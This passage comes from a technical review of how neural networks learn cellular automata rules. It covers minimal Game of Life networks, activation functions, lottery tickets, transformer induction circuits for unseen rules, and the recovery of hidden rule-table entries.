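| 001 | −1, −1, 1 | 0 |

When a neighbourhood matches the filter's pattern, the weighted sum plus the constant is 1. Each cell that differs lowers the result by 1, and the ReLU activation replaces negative results with 0. The filter's output is therefore 1 for its own pattern and 0 for the other seven. A second layer adds the five outputs, which gives the next state in the rule table. For the neighbourhood 011, only the third filter gives 1, so the next state is 1. For 111, all five filters give 0, so the next state is 0.

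The same method would take 140 filters for the Game of Life, but Gilpin's hand-made network needs only five. One copies the cell's own state, and the other four count live neighbours with different constants.

Gilpin then trained much larger networks, each with one layer of 3-by-3 filters, eleven layers applied to each position separately, and 100 units in every layer. Each network had about 112,000 parameters to learn a table of 512 entries. To generate the rules, he started with the one that sends every pattern to 0 and switched randomly chosen entries to 1, one at a time, until every entry was 1. He did this five times, and the networks learned all 2,560 of the resulting rules. Gilpin chose this depth so that a network could use as many or as few of the layers as necessary, although Ahmed and Davis later cited it as something the networks needed.

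To compare the rules, Gilpin applied each one to a random image and measured the entropy of the 3-by-3 patterns in the result. This entropy runs from 0 bits, when every cell is the same, to 9 bits, when all 512 patterns are equally common. Training looked much the same for every rule in the first 10 to 100 passes through the data. After that, the loss fell faster and further for low-entropy rules.

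Gilpin also measured how varied the patterns of active units were in each layer of the trained networks. For simple tables, different layers had specialised, and the network merged similar inputs in stages. For complex tables, its representation was shallower. This is probably because a table whose outputs are mostly the same has many similar patterns to merge, while a random table with as many 1s as 0s has few. "Complex" has a narrow meaning here, since even a rule that is easy to describe, the parity of all nine cells, reaches 9 bits.

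### The smallest network for the Game of Life

At the other extreme, Springer and Kenyon trained networks with no spare units. Their minimal network for one step of the Game of Life has two 3-by-3 filters, one unit that combines them and one output unit, with 25 parameters. They set the weights by hand to show that this network can compute the step. One filter raises the output as the number of live neighbours grows, and the other lowers it again when there are too many.

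Two convolutional filters and one further unit can compute a step of the Game of Life. Let u be the number of live neighbours, plus ½ if the cell itself is alive. A cell is alive at the next step exactly when u is 2.5, 3 or 3.5. Both filters compute u with a weight of 1 for each neighbour and ½ for the centre. The first filter then subtracts 2, the second subtracts 3, and both apply ReLU. The next unit subtracts twice the second output from the first and applies ReLU again, which gives a positive number for those three values of u and zero for all others.

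| Cell now | Live neighbours | u | First filter | Second filter | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alive | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alive | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dead | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alive | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The combined value is at least 0.5 for the three cases that lead to a live cell and 0 for all others, so the output unit only has to separate these two groups.

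When Springer and Kenyon trained this network from random weights, it learned the rule in 3 of 64 runs. Networks three times as wide, with six filters and 85 parameters, succeeded more than half the time.

The rule is easy to recover by other means. Elser (2020), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, points out that one can read it off two successive boards as a look-up table. For a rule with nine inputs, that takes a random board of several thousand cells. *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019) reports that a table, a decision tree and a neural network could each learn a perfect model of the Game of Life from a few transitions when each example was a single cell with its neighbourhood. Elser also built a network-like method that makes repeated adjustments until all the constraints hold, instead of using gradient descent. It recovered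 Rules 30 and 110 even from rows five steps apart.

The gap between what a network can represent and what it learns also appears outside the Game of Life. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) describes a hand-built deep network that computes the parity of n bits with a number of units proportional to n, but gradient descent did not find such a solution.

### Lottery tickets

Springer and Kenyon explain their results with an idea from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Frankle and Carbin trained a large network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. In the networks they studied, this could produce a small subnetwork, which they called a winning ticket, that learned well from those particular starting values. On this account, a large network succeeds because it contains many subnetworks and at least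 one is likely to have good starting values, while a minimal network has only one candidate.

The Game of Life results are compatible with this. Tripling the width to six filters gives 15 possible pairs, and 15 independent attempts at 3 in 64 would produce at least one success 51% of the time. Three independent attempts would do so only about 13% of the time, far less than the observed rate. However, the pairs share filters, so their chances aren't independent. With only three successes, the rate for minimal networks is also uncertain, and anything from 1% to 13% would be plausible.

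Springer and Kenyon tested how much initial weights matter by changing those of successful networks and training the networks again. Flipping the sign of a single weight lowered the success rate, and flipping up to eight lowered it further. Adding random noise to the weights also reduced it.

*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) shows how such luck can work in a simpler task, where a network has to sort inputs from four clusters, arranged like XOR, into two classes. Four hidden units are enough if each aligns with a different cluster. But with only four, two units often align with the same cluster and leave another uncovered, and training doesn't correct this. If each unit were assigned to a cluster at random, four units would cover all four clusters only 9% of the time, and ten units 78% of the time. The minimal Life network has a similar problem,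 because its two filters have to take different roles.

Extra width could also help a network correct a bad start. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) studied a large image-recognition network with 90% of its weights removed. With one removal method, the network reached 74.7% accuracy. Retraining it from the trained weights' signs and new random sizes gave 74.9%, while retraining from the trained sizes and random signs gave 70.9%, hardly better than a completely random start. About half of the signs had changed while the network was still dense, mostly early in training. In a model with a single ReLU unit, by contrast, training could not correct the signs from an unfavourable start.

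*Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) also found that the signs of the weights provide much of what a small network needs. It notes that methods for finding winning tickets either still do not work well on larger networks and datasets or avoid the problem by starting from partly trained weights.

Both explanations fit the success of wider Life networks and the damage from flipped signs. To distinguish them, an experimenter could extract the part of a wide network that ends up computing the rule, reset it to its initial weights and train it alone. If it learns the rule again, its initial weights were lucky, and if it fails, the rest of the network must have helped.

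### A different activation function

Ahmed and his co-author Q. Tyrell Davis doubted that extra width was necessary. They suspected that ReLU was a poor match for the Game of Life. ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, but a cell's chance of being alive at the next step rises and then falls as its number of live neighbours grows. A network of ReLU units has to produce this rise and fall by combining two filters with compatible weights.

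A quadratic function can do it with one. Using u as before, the expression

0.6 − (u − 3)²

is positive when u is 2.5, 3 or 3.5 and negative for every other possible value. Expanding the square gives only single cells and products of two cells, which is why second-order units were enough for Wulff and Hertz.

Ahmed and Davis kept the layout of the minimal network but gave each unit outside the output layer a second-degree polynomial activation function with three trainable coefficients. This borrows from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions instead of ordinary weights. In *Convolutional Kolmogorov Arnold Networks as an accurate alternative to Convolutional Neural Networks*, Michalski, Ferenc and Górka (2025) had already recovered the Game of Life with both convolutional Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and ordinary convolutional networks.

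The polynomial network learned the rule in all 128 runs with 34 trainable parameters. It also did so in all 128 runs with 29, when the weights after the first layer stayed at their random starting values. With the polynomial coefficients frozen instead, the success rate fell to 78%. Ahmed and Davis compared this with other activation functions in the same layout:

| Activation | What it does | Success rate | Runs |
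|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Learns a quadratic curve | 100% | 128 |
| PReLU | Like ReLU, but learns a slope for negative inputs | 97% | 128 |
| Square | Squares the input | 94% | 16 |
| SiLU | A smooth relative of ReLU with a slight dip | 94% | 16 |
| Absolute value | Makes negative inputs positive | 50% | 16 |
| LeakyReLU | Has a small fixed slope for negative inputs | 25% | 16 |
| CELU | Levels off gradually for negative inputs | 6% | 16 |
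| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Never fall as the input rises | 0% each | 16 each |

The lack of successful runs with ReLU is consistent with Springer and Kenyon's result. If the true success rate were 3 in 64, all 16 runs would fail 46% of the time.

The results show that a network of minimal size can reliably learn one step of the Game of Life by gradient descent, so the failures of minimal ReLU networks don't show that the task requires a larger network. The results also weaken the sign-flip test as evidence for lottery tickets. Of the networks that Ahmed and Davis perturbed and retrained, those with SiLU were harmed most by sign flips, yet they succeeded in 15 of 16 runs from ordinary random starts. A network can therefore be sensitive to sign flips even when successful starts are common.

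It is less clear why some activations work so much better. Having a turning point can't be the whole explanation, because the absolute value has one, like the square, but succeeded only half the time. Ahmed and Davis also froze PReLU's slope for negative inputs at 0.25, so that the function always rises, and 59% of 128 runs still succeeded.

That last result suggests that ReLU's flat part also contributes to the failures. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 for every input passes back no gradient, so training can't revive it. In the minimal network, the unit that combines the two filters has two weights and a constant. If all three start negative, the unit is dead from the start, and the network can only learn to give the same answer for every cell. When positive and negative starting values are equally likely, this happens in one run out of eight. A slope for negative inputs prevents it, as does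 having several such units side by side. But dead units are far too rare to account for all the failures, and they can't explain failures with sigmoid or tanh, which have no completely flat part.

The training algorithm also affects whether a network learns the rule. Ahmed and Davis used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life*, an informal notebook from 2020, describes a 23-parameter sigmoid network trained on all 512 neighbourhoods. With Adam, it often stayed stuck for thousands of passes through the data, apparently because its two filters did not take on different roles. With plain gradient descent, it learned the rule reliably within 200 passes. Bibin and Dereventsov's minimal tanh networks succeeded with Adam under other conditions. The ranking of activation functions might therefore change with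 another algorithm or other training data.

Ahmed and Davis tested only one rule, the Game of Life, for only one step, and a quadratic suits that rule unusually well. In HighLife, a close relative, a dead cell also comes alive when it has six live neighbours. The values of u that produce a live cell then fall into two separate ranges, and no single quadratic in u can pick out both. Parity is harder still to fit, because the answer changes with every additional live cell. A minimal polynomial network has two filters and applies a second polynomial to their combined output, so it can form more complicated curves than one quadratic. It is not known whether training would find the right curves as reliably as it does for the Game of Life.

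## Can a network predict an automaton whose rule it was never trained on?

The convolutional networks that learned the Game of Life stored its rule in their weights, so they would need new training for any other automaton. In a harder task, the rule changes with every example. The network receives the first few rows or grids that an unknown rule produced and must predict what follows while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and language models do something similar when they continue a pattern from examples in a prompt.

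A network can predict an automaton whose rule it was never trained on if it looks up what followed earlier occurrences of each neighbourhood pattern. A network trained on many rules might learn this procedure, or it might only learn to recognise the rules in its training set.

### An early test with convolutional networks

*Generalization over different cellular automata rules* (2021) tested this with a convolutional network that compresses its input and then expands it. The network received three or four successive grids (the paper gives both numbers) and predicted the next one. The rules resembled the Game of Life, but the numbers of live neighbours required for birth and survival were chosen at random. Some rules counted neighbours in a 3-by-3 block, others in blocks of up to 9 by 9. Each version of the network trained on 300 rules, and the scores are averages over five runs.

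| What is new in the test | Blocks in training | Blocks in the test | Cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting grids | 3×3 | 3×3 | 98.5% |
| Starting grids | 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 | 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 | 92.2% |
| Starting grids and rules | 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 | 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 | 77.7% |
| Starting grids, rules and a larger block | 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 | 9×9 | 70.5% |
| Starting grids, rules and a block of intermediate size | 3×3, 5×5, 9×9 | 7×7 | 77.5% |

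Random guessing scores about 51%. The network scored 15 percentage points lower on new rules than on the 300 rules it was trained on, so much of its skill was specific to those 300. It did best on rules under which most cells keep their state or most cells flip at every step. A network can do well on both kinds by copying or inverting the last grid, without inferring the rule table.

Block sizes outside the training range appear to be harder than sizes within it, but the seven-point gap between the last two rows may partly reflect block size itself. Even under familiar rules, accuracy fell as blocks got larger, from 98% for 3-by-3 blocks to 93% and 88% for the next two sizes. The paper also doesn't describe any check that the input grids contained enough information to predict the next grid.

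### Applying a rule and inferring it

To predict an automaton with an unfamiliar rule, a network has to infer the rule and apply it. In *AutomataGPT*, Berkovich, David and Buehler (2025) trained separate transformers for these two tasks. They used outer totalistic rules, the family that includes the Game of Life, on a 16-by-16 torus.

For the forward problem, the transformer received a grid and the complete rule table and had to predict the next grid. After training on 100 rules with 10,000 starting grids each, it got 197 of 200 test grids completely right under rules it had never seen. Versions trained on two or ten rules did far worse. A likely reason is that a few table entries are enough to tell ten rules apart, so a network can fit its training data without reading the rest of the table. With 100 rules, learning to read the table becomes more efficient than memorising each rule. This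 result shows that a transformer can follow a new rule it is given, which is easier than inferring the rule from a history.

The inverse problem was to infer the table from one grid and its successor. When Berkovich and colleagues applied the inferred tables to the first grid, they got up to 96% of the second grid's cells right. They also report a score of 82% for the tables themselves, but they count any table that reproduces the second grid as fully correct, even if some of its entries are wrong.

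Some such allowance is necessary because one pair of grids rarely determines the whole table. At a density of 0.5, about one cell in 512 is dead with no live neighbours, and the grid has only 256 cells. That entry is therefore missing from more than half of such grids, and three other entries are missing just as often. On sparse or crowded grids, many more entries are missing.

With 100 training rules, the accuracy of the reproduced grid no longer depended on how closely a test rule resembled the training rules. However, this analysis excluded perfect and invalid answers, so it covers only tables that were partly right.

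### Finding the neighbours in a flattened grid

Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined both parts of the task in *Spatial Induction Heads* and examined how the network performs it. Their transformers had only two layers and received no rule table. The position embeddings were learned, so the networks initially had no information about which cells were neighbours.

A transformer reads a sequence, so a grid has to be flattened row by row. A 6-by-6 torus with a marker after each row occupies 42 places, so a cell's own previous state is 42 places back. Its left and right neighbours are 43 and 41 places back, the cell above is 49 back and the cell below is 35 back. These distances change at the edges. For a cell in the first column, the left neighbour is in the last column, 37 places back.

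Kazemian and colleagues prove that a layer cannot reliably pick out the right cells on a torus if its attention depends only on distance in the sequence. The elementary case shows why. On a ring of 16 cells, each row takes 17 places, including its end marker. At the first cell of a row, the layer needs the last cell of the previous row, 2 places back, and not the cell 31 places back, which belongs to an even earlier row. At the fifteenth cell, where it has to predict the sixteenth, it needs the first cell of the previous row, 31 places back, and not the cell 2 places back, which is in the current row. Attention would therefore have to rank distance 2 above distance 31 at the first cell and below it at the fifteenth.

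Learned position embeddings avoid this contradiction because each position has its own vector. The proof does not cover rotary position encoding, which Guo and Liu used in a transformer whose errors on the Game of Life clustered at the border. The problem there looks similar, though, because the same distance corresponds to different neighbours in different columns.

### Gather, match and copy

Kazemian and colleagues describe a two-layer circuit that extends the induction heads researchers had found in language models. An induction head is one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer, and it looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The relevant text in a language model directly precedes the prediction, whereas in an automaton the first layer has to collect the relevant cells from scattered places.

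For example, suppose the network has the first two rows of Rule 110 from the start of this report and the first cell of the third row, and must predict the second cell of that row.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | ? | | | | | | |

A transformer predicts each element from the place just before it, so the work happens at cell 1 of row 3:

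1. **Gather.** The first layer collects the states of cells 8, 1, 2 and 3 from row 2, which are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The last three, 011, are the pattern that will determine cell 2. The first three, 101, are the pattern that produced cell 1, and the network keeps them so that later cells can use cell 1 as an example.
2. **Match.** The second layer compares 011 with the pattern behind every earlier cell. Only cell 5 of row 2 matches, because cells 4, 5 and 6 of row 1 were 0, 1 and 1.
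3. **Copy.** Cell 5 of row 2 is in state 1, so the network predicts 1, as Rule 110 requires.

The circuit would have nothing to copy for the next cell, because that cell's pattern, 111, has produced none of the cells so far.

The paper gives two ways to build the gathering layer. The first uses a separate head for each cell it collects, which means four heads for elementary rules. The second uses a single head, which mixes the collected states, and a small fully connected network that separates them. In both, the amount of position information needed depends on the neighbourhood and the number of dimensions, and does not grow with the grid.

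The network also has to give exact matches much more weight than partial ones. Attention never gives a cell a weight of exactly zero, so many patterns that agree in two of three cells can together outweigh a single exact match. Guo and Liu saw this in one of their transformers, whose filters supplied each cell's neighbourhood. It learned to match and copy but spread its attention too widely, and it completed 88.8% of rollouts. Its errors were concentrated on situations that had occurred only once or twice in the input.

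### Counting when the rule is random

Kazemian and colleagues also used random rules, under which each pattern leads to each state with a fixed probability. One earlier example is then not enough, and the best prediction comes from counting. Let n_c be the number of earlier times that the pattern c occurred, n_cy the number of those times that state y followed, and V the number of states. The best estimate of the probability of y is

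(n_cy + α) / (n_c + Vα).

The number α describes how the experimenters drew the probabilities. They set it to 1, so with two states, every probability of a 1 was equally likely in advance. If a pattern has occurred six times and a 1 followed four times, the estimated probability of a 1 is (4 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.625. For a pattern that has never occurred, every state gets probability 1/V. As α approaches zero, the formula becomes the simple look-up that suits deterministic rules, where one example of a pattern shows which state always follows it.

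Attention can carry out this calculation. If the second layer gives equal weight to all n_c matches and none to other cells, its output is the fraction of matches followed by each state, n_cy / n_c. Including one imaginary element with the weight of Vα matches, divided equally among the V states, adds α to each state's count and Vα to the total, which gives the formula.

The gathering layer has to weight all matches equally when the rule is random, because unequal weights distort the count. Under a deterministic rule, unequal weights don't matter because all matches agree. Sharper matching suppresses the wrong patterns, but it also magnifies any small errors from the first layer.

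### Results on held-out rules

The deterministic experiments covered elementary rules, rules with three states and radius 1, and two-dimensional rules that read a cell and its four nearest neighbours. Each network was trained on 50 million histories and tested on 500,000 histories from held-out rules. The ranges in the table cover both first-layer designs.

| | Elementary | Three states | Two-dimensional |
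|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the ring or torus | 16 | 32 | 6×6 |
| Rows or grids given | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Rows or grids predicted | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbourhood patterns | 8 | 27 | 32 |
| Cells correct in rollouts | 99.99–100% | 100% | 99.99–100% |
| Gap from the counting formula under random rules, in nats | 0.0019–0.0044 | 0.0004–0.0026 | 0.0013–0.0038 |

At least 97% of rollouts had no errors, even if every wrong cell was in a different rollout. In general, many rollouts can fail even when a high share of cells is correct.

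The histories for the random rules were longer, with ten given and ten predicted rows or grids. The gap between a network and the formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A forecaster who gives a 55% chance where the formula gives 50% has a gap of 0.005 nats, and every network's average was smaller than that. The networks were further from the probabilities that generated the histories, by 0.02 to 0.09 nats when they received the true earlier rows. Most of that distance comes from the limited evidence, since the formula only estimates those probabilities.

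Training on mirror images of the test rules could have made the test too easy, particularly among the 256 elementary rules. Kazemian and colleagues therefore kept equivalent elementary rules together when they split the data, so no test rule had its mirror image, or its version with 0 and 1 swapped, in the training set. Of the 88 equivalence classes, they used 70 (203 rules) for training, nine (28 rules) for validation and nine (25 rules) for testing.

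The other two splits were less strict. They kept rules together if they differed only in the names of the states, but not if they were mirror images. This hardly matters for a typical rule, because training used only 3.6 million of 7.6 trillion three-state rules and about 316,000 of 4.3 billion two-dimensional ones. But there are few nearly constant rules, and the researchers listed the smallest groups of two-dimensional rules completely before splitting them, so some test rules probably had a mirror image in training. The elementary networks did just as well with no mirror images of their test rules in training.

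### Evidence for the circuit

Kazemian and colleagues measured where the network directs its attention, because high scores do not show how it reaches its answers. On 20,000 test histories, much of the first layer's attention went to the cells that the circuit should gather, and much of the second layer's went to the earlier cells with a matching pattern.

They then blocked attention to those cells. Accuracy fell in all three families, whether they blocked the neighbours in the first layer or the matches in the second. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen cells made little difference.

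The first-layer result is more informative than the second-layer one. Blocking every match in the second layer removes all the direct evidence about the pattern, so any network that gets its evidence in that layer would fail. The drop still shows that the networks had no other complete way to reach the answer.

Another test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a given piece of information from a network's internal values. The probes could first recover the neighbourhood pattern after the first layer, at the stage where each design should have separated the gathered cells, and the probabilities for the next state after the second layer's attention. Together with the blocking tests, this is good evidence that the trained networks gather and match, though they may not use the exact weights of the mathematical construction.

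### Learned locality and built-in locality

Unlike convolutional networks, these transformers had to learn from data which cells to use. They succeeded, so attention can predict unseen local rules without built-in locality.

The networks had some help. Markers showed where each row ended, and the grid was always the same size. In one design, the first layer had as many heads as there were cells to gather, a number an experimenter can only choose by knowing the neighbourhood. The version with a single head did equally well without that hint.

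Learning locality can also be unreliable. Guo and Liu trained standard transformers of four sizes, also with learned position embeddings, on outer totalistic rules. On held-out rules, the average share of correct rollouts was 25.8% for the smallest, 85.6% for the next size, and 37.3% and 52.7% for the two largest. Even at the best size, the three runs ranged from 76.4% to 92.6%.

Several differences could explain why Kazemian and colleagues did so much better. Their two-dimensional rules used five cells instead of nine, and their rollouts were half as long. Their network for these rules was four times as wide as Guo and Liu's widest, and it processed about 250 million histories in training, compared with 20 million. They report one network for each combination of task and design, so their results don't show how often training succeeds.

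Guo and Liu also tried attaching to each cell the 3-by-3 block around it in the previous grid, which is much of what the gathering layer otherwise has to assemble. This added only 704 weights to the smallest transformer and raised its score from 25.8% to 99.9%. Using separate positions for row and column, which had worked for the Game of Life, helped less reliably. It raised the score of a medium-sized transformer from 82.6% to 99.3%, but a small one stayed below 18% with either kind of position.

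Built-in locality is not enough either. Training Guo and Liu's standard convolutional network five times as long raised its share of correct rollouts on held-out rules only from 18.9% to about 21%. Its filters combined all eight observed grids at once, so it had no ready way to store a situation together with its outcome. The version that reached 99.7% had filters that spanned two successive grids, so each could detect, for example, that a dead cell with three live neighbours had come alive. The network tallied these observations and looked up the current situation in the tally.

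Guo and Liu isolated the effect of this pairing by giving one transformer four kinds of memory that differed in which grids each stored item covered. Whenever an item included both a situation and what followed it, the network completed at least 99.8% of rollouts. When each item covered only a single grid, the network completed 87.9% with position embeddings and 15.6% without them. The helpful bias in this task therefore treats each cell as dependent on its neighbours and pairs each situation with its outcome.

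### Histories that contain every answer

Kazemian and colleagues kept a test history only if every neighbourhood pattern had already occurred in the part the network received. For an elementary rule, the four given rows provide 48 examples for the eight entries in its rule table. A network can therefore score 100% by looking up each answer, and the near-perfect results show that the transformers learned to do this. The results do not show which rule a network applies when several fit.

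The training histories had no such filter, so they could contain a pattern with no earlier example. The counting formula gives every state the same probability in that case, but a network trained on only 203 elementary rules might have learned which rule tables are more likely. If the input leaves one table entry undetermined, two rules fit, as Rules 110 and 111 did in the earlier example. A network trained on only one of the two might favour that one, even when the other produced the history.

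## What does a network predict where the examples do not show the answer?

When single-step examples leave out an entry of the rule table and the rule could be any table, the other entries don't determine the missing output, so a learner's prediction depends only on its inductive bias. A learner that knows the rule's family may be able to work out the output from the other entries. If the examples run for several steps, the missing output also affects later rows, which can reveal it indirectly.

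Rule 150 with the entry for 111 missing illustrates all three situations. The other seven entries fit both Rule 150, which sends 111 to 1, and Rule 22, which sends it to 0. A learner that knows the rule is linear can choose between them. The patterns 100, 010 and 001 all lead to 1, so the rule must be the XOR of all three cells, which sends 111 to 1. Knowing that the rule is totalistic would not help, because no other pattern contains three ones.

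### Why similar patterns give the wrong answer

A learner that goes by similarity does worse than guess here. The seven known entries, ordered by how many cells differ from 111, are:

| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output under Rule 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

The three nearest patterns all lead to 0, so a majority vote among them predicts 0, but the correct answer is 1. Counting all seven patterns equally also predicts 0, since four lead to 0 and three to 1. Gray proves that no weighting by similarity makes the correct answer win. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of patterns that differ in one, two and three cells, and suppose the weights never increase with distance. The total for 0 is 3w₁ + w₃ and the total for 1 is 3w₂, so the correct answer can at best tie. The same holds for every other entry of Rule 150, because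 flipping any one cell changes the output.

Decision trees fail for a related reason. A tree sorts the patterns into groups by fixing some of the cells, then predicts the majority output in each group. Under a parity rule, every group with at least two patterns has equally many outputs of 0 and 1, so removing one pattern always leaves a majority for the wrong answer. For example, if 111 is removed, the group whose left cell is 1 still contains 100, which leads to 1, and 101 and 110, which lead to 0. The tree therefore predicts 0 for 111, when the correct output is 1.

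### How a later row reveals the entry

In this example, a ring of seven cells follows Rule 150, and the learner's training examples leave out the output for the neighbourhood 111. In the first row below, only cell 4 has that neighbourhood.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After step 2, if ? is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
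| After step 2, if ? is 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two possibilities differ in cells 3, 4 and 5 after step 2. Those cells depend only on entries the learner has seen, such as 101 and 010. A learner that knows these entries and the true row after step 2 can therefore conclude that 111 leads to 1.

Gray trained small transformers in this situation, each with two layers, four attention heads per layer and 64 numbers to represent each cell. The training data were 20,000 random starting rows of 101 cells, each with the four rows that followed it. The network predicted one row at a time, using the same weights at all four steps, and received its own prediction as the input for the next step. At every step, the loss ignored the cells whose true neighbourhood was the hidden pattern.

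In the main version of the experiment, the network passed on its predicted probabilities without rounding them to 0 or 1. Gray calls this soft unrolling. It lets gradient descent trace an error in a later row back to the hidden cell that caused it.

### Which entries the networks recovered

Gray counted a run as a success if the network predicted at least 70% of the hidden cells correctly. The totals for Rule 150 mentioned earlier, 8 of 80 runs with shorter training and 47 of 60 with longer training, conceal large differences between the hidden entries:

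| Hidden pattern | Successes after 50 passes | Successes after 220 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 010 or 101 | 8 of 20 | not run |
| 001, 011, 100 or 110 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 000 or 111 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

These groups match the symmetries of the rule. Reversing left and right leaves Rule 150 unchanged, and so does swapping 0 and 1. These changes can turn 001 into 100 or 110, for example, but never into 000 or 010. Patterns that can be turned into each other this way had almost the same success rates, so most of the difference between entries is not due to chance.

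The failures show the networks' inductive bias most clearly. Accuracy on the hidden cells averaged 10.6% over the 80 shorter runs. Since each of the eight successes scored at least 70%, the other 72 runs must have averaged about 4% or less. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. The failed networks predicted the wrong output for almost every hidden cell, the one that similar patterns suggest.

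Networks that eventually succeeded went through the same stage. Accuracy on the hidden cells of Rule 150 stayed near zero until the network got about 85% of the visible cells right, then rose sharply. Gray's explanation is that a wrong value at a hidden cell produces clear errors in the next row only once the network can apply the rest of the table. Until then, those errors can't be distinguished from the network's other mistakes.

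Many of the successes were incomplete, however. The average over the 60 longer runs was 71.5%, so even if the 13 failures scored nothing, the successes averaged at most about 91%. A successful network that always gave the same output for the hidden pattern would score 100%, so some networks must have given different answers for the same neighbourhood in different places. A transformer can do this because it receives the whole row.

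Gray reports that on two of the eight patterns, some runs found a consistent alternative rule. The later rows determine the entry, so it is unclear how a rule can be wrong at the hidden cells and still fit all the other cells. Soft unrolling may explain this. The network could write 0.4 at a hidden cell, which counts as a 0 in the score, and then treat 0.4 as a 1 when it computes the next row. Rounding between steps would prevent this, but it also makes training harder.

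### Other rules and more hidden entries

Similarity alone does not determine which hidden entries a transformer can recover. Under Rule 30, the three patterns nearest to 110 suggest the wrong output, yet all ten runs recovered the right one after 50 passes. For 111, the nearest patterns suggest the right output, but only seven of ten runs recovered it. For 100, the nearest patterns suggest the wrong output, and no run recovered the right one.

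Gray also used two radius-2 rules, called D and G, which have 32 table entries each. With eight entries of Rule D hidden, the outcome depended on how the network was trained:

| Training on Rule D | Accuracy on hidden cells | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, probabilities passed on | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounded between steps | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

The training examples gave the one-step networks no evidence about the hidden entries. All ten networks scored close to the 62.5% that always guessing the same value would score. Their random starting weights differed, so this narrow range suggests that they tended towards similar predictions, though the overall score doesn't show which entries they got right.

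Rounding made recovery unreliable but did not prevent it. In a separate experiment with rounding on Rule 30, 10 of 60 runs recovered entries for which the three nearest patterns suggest the wrong output.

When Gray hid more of Rule D, the networks succeeded in all ten runs with 14 entries missing but failed in all ten with 16 missing. Gray attributes success mainly to the number of visible entries, which supply the indirect evidence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because networks recovered Rule G in all ten runs with only eight entries visible. Success must also depend on how much the visible entries reveal about the missing ones.

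### Do the results refute interpolation?

Gray presents the experiment as evidence against the view that transformers can only interpolate, that is, predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. The experiment refutes a strong version of that view, because some transformers found the right answer even though no training target showed it and predicting from similar neighbourhoods would give the wrong one.

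But the training data contained the answer, because two steps always determine the hidden outputs. After two steps, Gray's equation solver had on average about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns, apparently one unknown for each hidden cell in a row of 101. Under a fixed rule, all hidden cells share one output, which takes far less evidence to determine. A program could try 0 and 1 for the missing entry and keep the one that fits the second row.

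The methods that Gray proves must fail are given only the seven known entries, so they lack this evidence. Gray did give later rows to two of them: random forests, which combine many decision trees, and voting among the nearest examples. On the two patterns tested, the larger forest got the visible cells right but only 0.2% to 0.4% of the hidden ones. Voting got 36% to 43% of the hidden cells right, still worse than guessing. However, both methods predicted every later row directly from the starting row, so nothing required their answers for a hidden cell in the first predicted row to agree with those for the second.

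The transformer's rollout computes each row from the one before with the same function, which builds in the assumption that one rule holds at every step. The experimenter supplied this inductive bias, and it matches the automaton exactly. A fair test of interpolation would put a similarity-based method into the same rollout and adjust its outputs to reduce errors in later rows.

The experiment shows that a transformer can recover an entry from its consequences, even when similar examples suggest a different value. It gives no evidence that transformers predict parity when the data do not determine the entry. The one-step runs on Rule D are the closest test of that, and all ten failed.

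Gray also analysed two networks that had learned Rule 150 perfectly. Disabling either layer destroyed most or all of their accuracy on the hidden pattern, and the correct output became readable only after the second layer. A polynomial fitted to the networks' outputs had large terms for combinations of cells, which Gray takes as confirmation that the networks compute XOR. The fit adds little to the evidence that the networks gave the right output for every pattern, because a polynomial with eight coefficients can fit any table with eight entries exactly.

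In a second experiment, Gray trained transformers on chains of two operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as XOR followed by OR. The seven operations made 49 ordered pairs, and each network trained on 48 of them. The network had to work out which operations had produced a given result, then apply them. Accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8% across all 49 choices, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity-based method. The networks had seen both operations in other pairs, so they could solve the missing pair by assuming that each operation works the same way in every pair. On seven pairs for which Gray lists detailed results, a program that built a table for each operation and tried every combination scored at least 99%, while the transformers scored between 11.6% and 73.2%.

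### When the rule's family supplies the answer

Guo and Liu tested whether networks can learn such an assumption about a whole family of automata. At the fourth level of their experiment, described earlier, a network has to fill in a missing table row by reversing the outcome for a cell in the opposite state with the same number of live neighbours.

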